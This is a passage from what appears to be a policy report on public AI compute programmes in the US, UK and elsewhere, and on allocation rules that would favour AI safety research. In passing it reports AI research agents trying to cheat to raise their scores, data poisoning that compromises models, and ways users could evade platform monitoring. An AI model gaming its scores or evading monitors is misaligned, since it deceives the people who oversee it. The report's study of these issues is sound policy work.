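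Safety's share of all AI research is also small. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown's CSET, estimated that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety, though the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over those years. The pilot's share may be higher than 2%, but the sample is too small to show this. If only 2% of the pilot's projects were about safety, a random sample of 15 would still include at least one safety project about a quarter of the time. The observatory also used its own definition of safety, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

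A low share is not necessarily a failure. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public compute support work that companies are likely to neglect. They counted research on interpretability, safety and security as such work, along with unconventional ideas and open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases. One of Microsoft's finalists, a model for finding drugs against a rare nerve disease, might well meet that standard. The projects in the AI Alliance's list that reduce the memory a language model needs would be harder to justify on those terms, since companies already have a strong incentive to do that.

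### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), at Northeastern University, is the clearest example of public computing built for safety-relevant research. NSF gave it $9 million in 2024 to let US researchers see the internal computations of large language models. That equals about 16 typical NSF research grants.

NDIF keeps a large open-weight model loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program with NNsight, the project's free software, that marks the points in the model where they want to read or change a value. They can test the program on a small model on their own computer before sending it to NDIF. The server runs the large model, makes the changes and returns only the requested values. Many people can use the same copy of the model in turn, so the chips spend less time idle and researchers don't each need 810 gigabytes of memory to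 run a short experiment.

To find which part of a model stores the fact that Paris is in France, a researcher could run a sentence about Paris, save the values at one layer, and insert them while the model runs a sentence about Rome. If the model then places Rome in France, that layer probably carries the information. A safety researcher can use the same method to look for the part of a model that leads it to refuse a dangerous request.

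NDIF reduces the shortages of chips and engineering staff, and NAIRR contributes time on DeltaAI, the Illinois supercomputer. NDIF can't give researchers the internals of a closed model, because it can run only models whose parameters it holds. In 2026, NSF was still describing the benefits as future ones and gave no figures for users or papers, so the project's output is hard to compare with its cost. The software has value beyond safety, since a researcher who finds where a model stores facts may also learn how to make it store more.

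### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme paid researchers directly. NSF launched it in 2023 with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million over two funding rounds, in 2023 and 2024. The first awards totalled nearly $11 million.

The programme defined safety unusually strictly. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. Such a project would have qualified under the second aim of the NAIRR pilot's first call. Any funding programme could apply a rule like this if its reviewers knew the field well enough.

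The programme was small and offered competitions in only those two years. AI Forge, a university research forum that NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced on 1 June 2026, could succeed it for national security work. Griffin (2026) reported in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* that it would cover interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with $750,000 to $3 million for each project. At that stage the agencies were only asking universities for information. If they go ahead, a handful of the larger projects would cost as much as half of NAIRR's 2026 appropriation and would pay for people as well as machines.

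### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, opened a computing cluster exclusively for safety research. Academics could apply to use its 256 A100 GPUs for free. Together, the GPUs are about as fast as 100 H100s, or 6% as fast as the federal machines available to the NAIRR pilot in January 2026. At the prices Khandelwal and colleagues reported, similar hardware would cost up to $6.4 million to buy, or about $21 million to reserve from Amazon for five years.

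Because all its users work on safety, a fairly small cluster can supply as much safety computing as a much larger general one. The cluster and the federal machines would supply equal amounts if 6% of the federal machines' time went to safety. Zou, Wang and colleagues ran many of their experiments on the cluster, and their attack became a standard test for defences.

A cluster reserved for safety research also has drawbacks, because its owner decides what counts as safety and it could close if donations fall. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, so a researcher who thinks those risks are exaggerated might hesitate to depend on its cluster. NAIRR has a broader base of support and a public review process, but it gives safety researchers no priority.

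### Can safety research be separated from capabilities research?

Counting safety projects assumes that people can recognise them. Ren, Basart and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tested part of this assumption in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one number, a weighted sum of its standardised scores, with the weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible between models. This number captured about three quarters of the variation in the scores, which makes it a reasonable measure of general capability. They then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety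 benchmark followed this number.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability. More capable models did better on popular tests of truthfulness, knowledge about ethics, and how well a chatbot satisfies its users, so a developer could report progress on these "safety" tests just by training a larger model. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and social bias had little correlation with capability. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

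Even two measures of calibration could differ in how closely they tracked capability. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, averages (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A model can improve this score by getting more answers right, so the score followed capability closely. Another measure, which compares the model's average confidence with its actual success rate, had little connection with capability. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers choose measures of the second type.

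The study is good evidence about benchmarks but weaker evidence about research projects, because a correlation across models doesn't show that work on one property improves the other. Companies with the largest models also tend to spend the most on safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Safety gains that come with capability are also still valuable. A medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, even if it didn't take a safety programme to produce it. But Ren and colleagues were concerned with where to spend scarce safety money, and distinguishing gains that come with capability from those that don't is useful for that purpose.

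It is harder to apply to interpretability, which has few agreed benchmarks. The Boston University project in the AI Alliance's list, "Interpreting and Improving Multimodal LLMs", openly has both aims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example of the same problem. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into commercial products. A reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have classified it as safety research without foreseeing its largest effect.

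Classification is still useful despite this difficulty. A method for compressing a model's memory is easy to distinguish from a test of whether the model deceives its users. Of the 20 projects in the sample, 15 were clearly not about safety, three clearly were, and two could be argued either way. Reclassifying those two would change the estimate by at most ten percentage points.

### Will automated research make compute scarcer?

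If AI systems can do safety research, a university may need fewer research staff and more computing. Anthropic tested this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), with a problem from oversight research. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. The measure of success is the share of the lost performance that the strong model recovers:

(score after weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

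A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the bad labels did no harm. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after about 800 total hours. This cost around $18,000, including the experiments.

For a university, that is about a tenth of a typical NSF grant's yearly value. It is also close to the $16,000 in model access that one team requested in the pilot's sample applications, so NAIRR can already support a single project of this kind. But a professor who was previously limited by the number of students could now start dozens, so demand for computing could rise much faster than the number of applicants.

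The experiment's cost was low partly because the strong model had only about four billion parameters and the agents could score each idea automatically. Their best method worked less well on coding than on mathematics, and it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own commercial models. The agents would have to experiment on much larger models to find methods that work at that scale. Training a model 100 times larger on the same amount of data takes about 100 times as much compute.

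Some of the agents also tried to raise their scores by cheating, and people had to detect it. Much of safety research can't be scored automatically, including whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is true or whether a test would catch a deceptive system. Automation would make experiments easier to design and leave experienced researchers with more results to check. Problems with clear scores will probably be limited more by computing, and other problems by expert attention.

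Academics would depend more on companies, too. The best research agents run on closed models, so a public supercomputer can run their experiments but not the agents themselves. NAIRR could buy access to these agents, which the pilot already provides through donated credits, or support agents built on open-weight models. The pilot has begun to support similar work outside safety. One of Microsoft's finalists, at Washington University in St. Louis, plans AI tools that propose hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease, test them against data and criticise the results. It also plans an open benchmark for such systems, which could help safety researchers judge how far to trust the agents they use.

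### Can academics check companies' claims?

University researchers can publish results that a company would rather withhold, but they can check only some kinds of claims the company makes.

Academics are well placed to check claims about methods. If a developer announces that a training technique stops models from deceiving users, a university group can apply the technique to an open-weight model and look for deception. The group needs chips, which NAIRR can supply, but not the company's permission. If the technique fails on the open model, it may still work on the company's own, but the company would have to explain why the results differ.

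Claims about a particular product are much harder to check. The pilot gives researchers access to more than a thousand models on Microsoft's cloud, but they can use OpenAI's closed models only by sending prompts and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of testing misses serious problems. An auditor who has the parameters can search for attacks more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity, and retrain it to check whether dangerous abilities remain. A tester who has only prompts and finds no problems can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was poor.

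Companies can also stop safety tests of their models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms of use often forbid the behaviour a safety tester has to imitate, so researchers risk losing their accounts. They asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith. Public compute does not protect researchers from suspensions or lawsuits.

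The pilot's first call required all results to be open and publishable, which protects academics from pressure to hide what they find. But companies usually ask outsiders to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing an unreleased model, and a researcher who signed one might be unable to meet the pilot's terms. The rule also made no exception for a working attack that criminals could copy.

Another problem is that applicants for a full award may wait more than three months to start. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and it can say the new version fixes any problems the researchers find. Start-up awards begin sooner, so they are better suited to testing new products if researchers can finish the work in three months.

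## Which allocation rules would favour safety research?

NSF could give safety projects priority on NAIRR's computers, help them get access to models, or pay their staff. Priority helps only if qualified safety researchers are already waiting for computing time. If they lack staff or a model to study, the time will be left unused or given to applicants who relabel other work as safety research.

### Putting protective technology first

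Differential technology development is the idea that people should speed up technologies that protect against a danger and hold back those that create it. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares the approach to developing low-emission technologies to curb climate change, and suggests bringing forward defences, safety technologies and less risky substitutes. In AI, a scanner for malicious code would be a defence, and a narrow model that can't do anything dangerous might substitute for a general one.

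The order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast each one comes. Suppose that in five years AI systems can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, and a reliable defence takes six. A public programme that speeds up both by six months still leaves a year without protection. If it brings the defence forward by six months and the attack by one month, the unprotected period falls to seven months.

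A public compute programme has to consider what its other users do as well as how much safety work it supports. NAIRR can't slow down companies, which have far more computing power, but NSF can choose which projects lose time to safety research. Taking time from a team that makes language models cheaper to train would slow work on AI capabilities as well as support safety research. Taking it from a team studying crop disease would support the same safety research without slowing capabilities work, and the public would lose the crop research.

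Sandbrink and colleagues said the approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival. They found that both are sometimes possible, and presented the approach as one consideration among several in governing research. For NAIRR, foreseeing the effects is the harder condition to meet, because reviewers can't always tell from a proposal whether the work is safety or capabilities research.

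Nielsen later raised a more basic objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give whoever uses it, so a system that reliably obeys its owner could still be disastrous. If he is right, a rule that favours everything called "safety" could increase the risk. The objection is strongest against research that makes models more useful and obedient, and much weaker against testing models for dangerous abilities or defending computers and hospitals against the misuse of AI.

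### Two proposals for NAIRR

*Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* argued in 2022 that NAIRR should offer access to large existing models as well as computing time. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane wrote it while at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. They expected developers to keep their best models private and let outsiders use them only through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to a model on the developer's machines. An academic with plenty of GPUs would then still be unable to study the most important systems.

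Their case also rested on cost. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 used at most 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each. At the price then of $0.06 per thousand tokens, those 400,000 tokens would have cost $24, while training GPT-3 cost around $4.6 million. They calculated that even at $100 per study, $9.5 million would pay for five such studies by each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States, and training one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher cost about that much.

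The prediction was partly right. The strongest models of 2026 are mostly closed, but Meta, DeepSeek and others have released large open-weight models, so academics can study more without an API than Anderljung and colleagues expected. Some research has also become much more expensive than the bias study they used as an example. Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers cost around $18,000, or 750 times as much. Studying an existing model is still far cheaper than training a new one.

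Besiroglu and colleagues focused instead on giving public compute to research that companies neglect. Companies have some reason to find flaws in their models, since a more reliable model is easier to sell. But customers find AI risks hard to judge, companies don't bear all the harm they cause, and the first company to market often gains the most. Regulators also struggle to write safety requirements for systems they don't fully understand.

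Another useful test for safety projects is whether companies would do the work without public support. Companies already pay for research that makes chatbots refuse obviously harmful requests, because embarrassing answers drive customers away. They have less reason to publish evidence that a whole class of safeguards fails. Reviewers who apply this test could favour research into such failures without having to settle what counts as safety. Its weakness is that outsiders don't know what companies are studying in private.

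Besiroglu and colleagues also supported structured access and suggested that NAIRR could set a standard procedure for it. They left several design questions open, including how to protect a company's intellectual property without blocking serious research, and how to stop well-known universities from getting all the access.

### A reserved share of capacity

The simplest rule reserves a fixed share of compute for safety projects. Suppose NAIRR has 100 units of compute a year. Safety projects use five, but competent safety teams could use 12 well, which we call credible demand. The table shows what happens if all safety projects draw on the reserve.

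| Units reserved | Real safety work | Gain | Idle or relabelled | Left for other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 92 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 88 |
| 20 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 80 |
| 20, with unused time released | 12 | 7 | 0 | 88 |

Reserving 20 units for safety research adds at most seven units of real safety work, the same as reserving 12. The extra eight units either sit idle or go to projects that applicants have relabelled as safety research. If relabelled projects take all eight, NSF will report that safety research receives 20% of NAIRR when the true share is 12%.

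If an operator reserves computing time for safety research, releasing the unused part to other projects removes most of the waste. Supercomputers already run jobs from a queue, so the operator could run safety jobs first, up to a limit, and give any spare time to everyone else. Other applicants would then have less reason to relabel their projects as safety research, since they could use the spare time anyway. The rule would be easy to run once someone had decided which projects qualify. That decision needs specialist reviewers, and an operator under pressure to fill the reserve might accept weak cases.

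Credible demand is the hardest number to estimate. NSF could base an estimate on highly rated safety proposals that were rejected or cut back, though this would miss researchers who never applied. A guaranteed reserve might increase demand over time, because a university could hire a safety researcher knowing that computing would be available. NSF could set the reserve near present demand and raise it whenever good projects filled it.

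### A scoring criterion

Reviewers could instead give a proposal extra points for its contribution to safety. Suppose a project needs 80 points out of 100 to win computing time. A ten-point bonus would be enough for a safety project that scores 74, but not for one that scores 60. The bonus changes the result only for projects near the cutoff, so it has little effect when there is enough computing time for every competent proposal.

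This rule adds little work because it uses the existing review. It also keeps NAIRR open to every subject and sets no quota. Its main weakness is that any team can add a paragraph about trustworthiness. Before awarding the points, reviewers could apply the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems rule against projects that mainly improve ordinary performance. They could also check the final report for the safety work the team promised.

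A 2026 competition for time on Britain's public AI machines shows how the review method affects such a rule. According to the UK government's *AI open access call*, applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own bid. This saves the agency money on outside reviewers, but specialists in fusion or medicine could be judging whether a safety experiment is sound. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, and a partial lottery can decide between proposals of similar quality. Bonus points would therefore matter only if they moved a proposal into a higher tier.

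One of the British criteria, on ethical and responsible research, covers how a team will manage the ethical issues in its own project, so a careful team building a more capable model could score well. A safety criterion would have to cover what other people could learn from the project about preventing harm from AI.

### Calls limited to safety

A separate call for safety proposals lets safety projects compete only with one another. NSF can write the eligibility rules around specific problems and choose reviewers who know those problems. It could issue a narrower call than the NAIRR pilot's first one, for example by requesting tests that detect deception or methods that keep a model's safeguards working after someone retrains it.

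The agency has to run an extra competition, which includes writing the call and recruiting reviewers. Safety is a small field, so many qualified reviewers will know the applicants or compete with them for jobs and grants. A call with fixed dates also works poorly for computing time, because if too few good proposals arrive, the agency must lower its standards, wait for another round or release the time.

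Applicants can still relabel their work as safety research, but a narrow question makes this harder. For example, a team that compresses models would need to explain how its project detects deception. The drawback is that narrow questions favour problems officials already understand. A programme could run one call on specified problems and leave a few awards open to unexpected ideas.

Administrators can quickly limit a call for proposals to particular subjects. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) ran from 30 June to 7 July. It invited university and public researchers developing frontier AI capabilities, and its priorities included embodied AI, materials and defence. A similar call for safety research would be no harder to administer, although a one-week deadline favours teams that already have a proposal.

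### Structured access to models

Anderljung and colleagues wanted NAIRR to build a platform where researchers could question, compare and fine-tune models (train them further on a particular task). Researchers could spend their NAIRR allowance on models hosted on public machines or on their developers' machines. The platform would also support interpretability research without letting users download a model's parameters.

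Such a platform would need engineers, security staff and a budget for running models. The largest obstacle would be getting companies to take part. Anderljung and colleagues suggested paying them, protecting their intellectual property with strong cybersecurity, and appealing to their wish for public trust. They also proposed starting with models built by academics, which would test the system before companies had to rely on it. NAIRR could expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to make it available on the platform.

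Researchers would get easy access to most models but, to limit misuse, would have to apply separately for the dangerous ones. Staff would watch for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. A determined user could try to avoid detection by spreading requests over several accounts or describing harmful requests as a safety test. Strict monitoring would catch some of this but also interrupt genuine safety testers, who have to request harmful content to see whether a model refuses.

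Companies could also undermine the arrangement by offering an older model, withholding access to its internal activity, or leaving its safety filters on. NAIRR could set minimum terms before paying, such as access to the current version and freedom to publish, but a company that disliked the terms could stay out.

Access to models favours safety research only if another rule determines who gets it, since a start-up building a sales assistant would value the same platform. Some safety projects also need raw compute, which model access can't replace. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a study of whether stories about dangerous AI make a model behave worse. Geodesic Research, working with Britain's AI Security Institute, built language models from scratch so that it could control all the text they learned from, which it couldn't have done with a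 finished model from OpenAI.

### Review of risky projects

In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) recommended closer review for projects that use more compute. A small project would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. A large one would follow NIST's guidance on managing AI risk and agree in advance on how to release its results. It might also need an outside audit, or give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for finding flaws.

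They chose compute as the trigger because larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and because people are bad at predicting how others will use a system. A model that searches for medicines, for example, can also search for poisons. An operator can measure compute before training starts, but the harm may appear only after release. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues gave the British government similar advice about tiered access in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*.

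The threshold is hard to set at NAIRR's size. Heim and Anderljung suggested a fraction of the compute used to train leading models, with different levels for different fields. One per cent of Grok 4's estimated training compute would be 5×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what all the pilot's federal machines could perform in a year, so almost no NAIRR project would reach it. The threshold would have to be about 0.004% of Grok 4's total to catch the sample request for 50,000 A100-hours that reviewers rated excellent.

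A low compute threshold for review would send many harmless projects to a committee, while a high one would miss a small biology model that could help someone make a toxin. A rule based on both compute and subject would be better, so that any project on pathogens got a review whatever its size. Adapting an open-weight model also takes little compute, so reviewers would have to consider what the starting model can already do.

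A team could avoid review by splitting a large run into several awards or finishing the training elsewhere. NAIRR could add up the awards to related teams and inspect actual use, but it couldn't track a model moved to private machines. Each review also takes expert time and delays the project. The rule may prevent some harm, but it doesn't produce any safety research. It could even slow safety testers down if they need the same review as developers because they handle dangerous models.

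### Direct grants

Grants can pay for salaries, human test subjects and time on a company's model. A grant for one project costs far more than an hour of computing time, and the agency has to check the spending as well as the science. Applicants can evade the purpose of a safety grant by using it for work they had already planned, or by moving a student from one project title to another. Milestones, published results and site visits help limit this, though they can't show what a team would have done without the grant.

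The example of 100 units suggests how to combine grants and machines. If the 100 units represent the pilot's federal machines in January 2026, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, the eight units that safety researchers could not use would be equivalent to 136 H100s. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $4 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

If 500 projects shared the machines equally, each would use a fifth of a unit, so it would take 40 more projects to fill the eight units. Forty average NSF grants would cost $7.7 million a year, or $23 million over three years, more than five times the price of the chips. A few very large projects could fill the time with fewer people, but even the autoencoders Google trained for its Gemma 2 models would need only about 0.3 of a unit.

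A programme that wants more safety research should increase both its grants and the computing time it reserves for that research, because money spent only on chips would leave many of them idle for lack of researchers with good experiments to run. Joint awards, in which the same panel approves a salary and computing time, would also prevent researchers from winning one and then failing to get the other. If AI agents take over much of the experimental work, the best split of funding will shift from salaries towards computing.

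### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's equivalent of NAIRR, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), now has two main machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, each with a GPU comparable to an H100. It therefore has about three times the computing power of the federal machines in the NAIRR pilot, although Britain has a fifth of the US population. Zenith replaced an older machine, Dawn, which had supported over 350 projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. The University of Cambridge put the cost of increasing its AIRR capacity sixfold at £36 million.

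The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised over £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The resource would be open to everyone, but it would favour national priorities and "big bets over small wins" rather than spread its capacity thinly. The government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the AIRR's purpose as making up for a shortage of public compute, which it links to AI innovation and economic growth.

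The roadmap provides for safety research through a track for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. It guarantees AISI dedicated access for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and researching frontier risks. AISI decides how to use its allocation. The passage that makes the guarantee gives no percentage, so outsiders can't compare the allocation with the 20 units in the example.

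Reserving computing time for an organisation avoids many of the problems with reserving it for a subject. AISI's staff decide which work gets the time, so an outside team can't qualify by relabelling its project. The staff also know which experiments need large machines. However, independent researchers have to become AISI's partners to benefit, and one institution decides what gets studied based on its own view of risk. In the United States, NSF could make a similar arrangement with CAISI, though CAISI's 2026 budget of at most $10 million would limit how much computing its staff could use well.

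The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes two AISI projects. In one, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred corrupted documents in a language model's training data could compromise the model, far fewer than developers had expected an attacker to need. The other was the study of stories about dangerous AI. Both required researchers to control a model's training, which suggests that the reserve supports work that researchers could not do with access only to finished models.

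They are still only two examples, and the university that runs the machine chose them. Isambard-AI had close to 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for computing time was oversubscribed, but that doesn't show how many researchers wanted the time for safety work.

The other tracks favour different goals. The 2026 open access call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, but no money for salaries. Safety was not among the six priority areas, which included medicine, fusion energy and AI for scientific discovery. A safety team could have applied under scientific discovery, but only by presenting its work as a contribution to science.

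Start-ups can also get large awards of compute. The Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million government effort to build up British AI companies, has its own guaranteed track. Each company it backs can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is enough to run about 114 of Isambard-AI's chips for a year. Britain thus reserves time on the same public machine for both safety testing and commercial development. Whether this improves the order in which technologies arrive depends on how much compute each use gets and on what the companies build.

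### The Alignment Project

AISI also gives grants through the Alignment Project. The UK government launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and its funding later grew to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Recipients could also get credits for cloud computing and company models, and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

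This design suits safety researchers better than computing time alone, and it makes it harder to relabel other work as safety research. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, the call asked for ways to reduce the safety and security risks of misaligned systems and set out priority research questions. A team working on medical images would have trouble fitting that description. The institute accepted applicants from many disciplines, so the call's narrow aim still left room for a wide range of methods.

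The money came from a coalition that includes governments, charities and companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Their support paid for more research than AISI could have funded alone, but researchers might hesitate to criticise a company that could fund their next grant. AISI runs the project, which offers some protection against this.

Continuity is a more immediate problem. The UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A university can't plan a research group around a single round. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 smaller awards for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI risks, worth up to £200,000 each and no more than £4 million in total. It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its results, since research that began after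 the 2025 awards will take time to publish and longer to affect how companies build models.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 combines AI regulation with plans for public compute. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also provides for a group of academics, technical experts, labour representatives and others to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. CalCompute is meant to support safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI and to widen access to computing.

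The act did not pay for any machines, and work on CalCompute depended on a later appropriation. The design is due by January 2027, so there are no results to compare with Britain's. The act also doesn't require developers to give CalCompute's users access to their models. CalCompute's designers could still connect the two parts of the law by giving priority to researchers who test developers' published claims. Without such a rule, a cluster that must serve safety, fairness and access could end up with as broad a mix of projects as the NAIRR pilot.

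New York's $400 million Empire AI has been running its first machine, at the University at Buffalo, since 2024. It supports AI research for the public good, and researchers get access through its member universities and research institutions. This keeps the rules simple because each member already knows who its researchers are. But it also means that the amount of safety research depends on the members' interests, and that a safety specialist at a college outside the group is not entitled to use the machine. Any member could set aside part of its computing time for safety research without the others' agreement.

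The European Union shares supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and participating countries. By late 2025, it had chosen 19 sites as AI Factories, which offer computing and technical help, mainly to start-ups, small companies and researchers. Their stated aim is to help Europe develop competitive and trustworthy AI. The UK government noted that British researchers can use some of these machines because the UK belongs to EuroHPC.

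Companies can apply to the AI Factories for a small trial or a larger project, much as NAIRR applicants can choose between start-up and full awards. Size and readiness are easier to check than a contribution to safety, so this system is quick to run. But "trustworthy" describes the AI that Europe wants its companies to build, and a firm can meet that aim with a reliable product without publishing anything that helps others prevent harm. The European scheme is far larger than CalCompute or Empire AI, but it does not necessarily support more safety research.

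### The political cost

NAIRR's supporters back it for different reasons, and it could lose some of them if its allocation rules strongly favoured safety research. The computing that other users lose is a rough measure of this risk. In the example, reserving 12 units for safety would reduce the other projects' share from 95 units to 88, a loss of about 7%. Reserving 20 without releasing unused time would reduce their share by 16%, and more than half of the computing they lost would go unused, which would give a university that had just lost a medical project good reason to complain.

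Most sponsors of the CREATE AI Act could defend a rule that gives priority to testing whether AI systems are secure and reliable, because companies, hospitals and the armed forces all need to know. A rule that gives priority to preventing loss of control would appeal to fewer of them. The broader rule is easier to pass, but applicants could also evade it more easily, so NSF would need stricter rules in its calls for proposals than Congress is likely to put in the law.

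Leaving out a preference for safety research also has a drawback, because the mix of projects then depends on who applies and on reviewers who trust teams with experience of similar work. Those teams are more likely to train models or apply them to science than to look for flaws in them. Safety groups endorsed the 2026 bill even though it no longer contained most of the earlier safety rules, so the sponsors had little reason to restore them.

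Separate grants for safety researchers would avoid part of this conflict. NSF could pay for them from its research budget or share the cost with philanthropic funders, as it did for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Recipients could then compete for NAIRR time under the ordinary rules. Medical and farming projects would keep their access, and nobody would have to guess how much NAIRR time to reserve for safety research. The grants would still compete with other research for NSF's money, and a future administration could end them as easily as it could change NAIRR's priorities.
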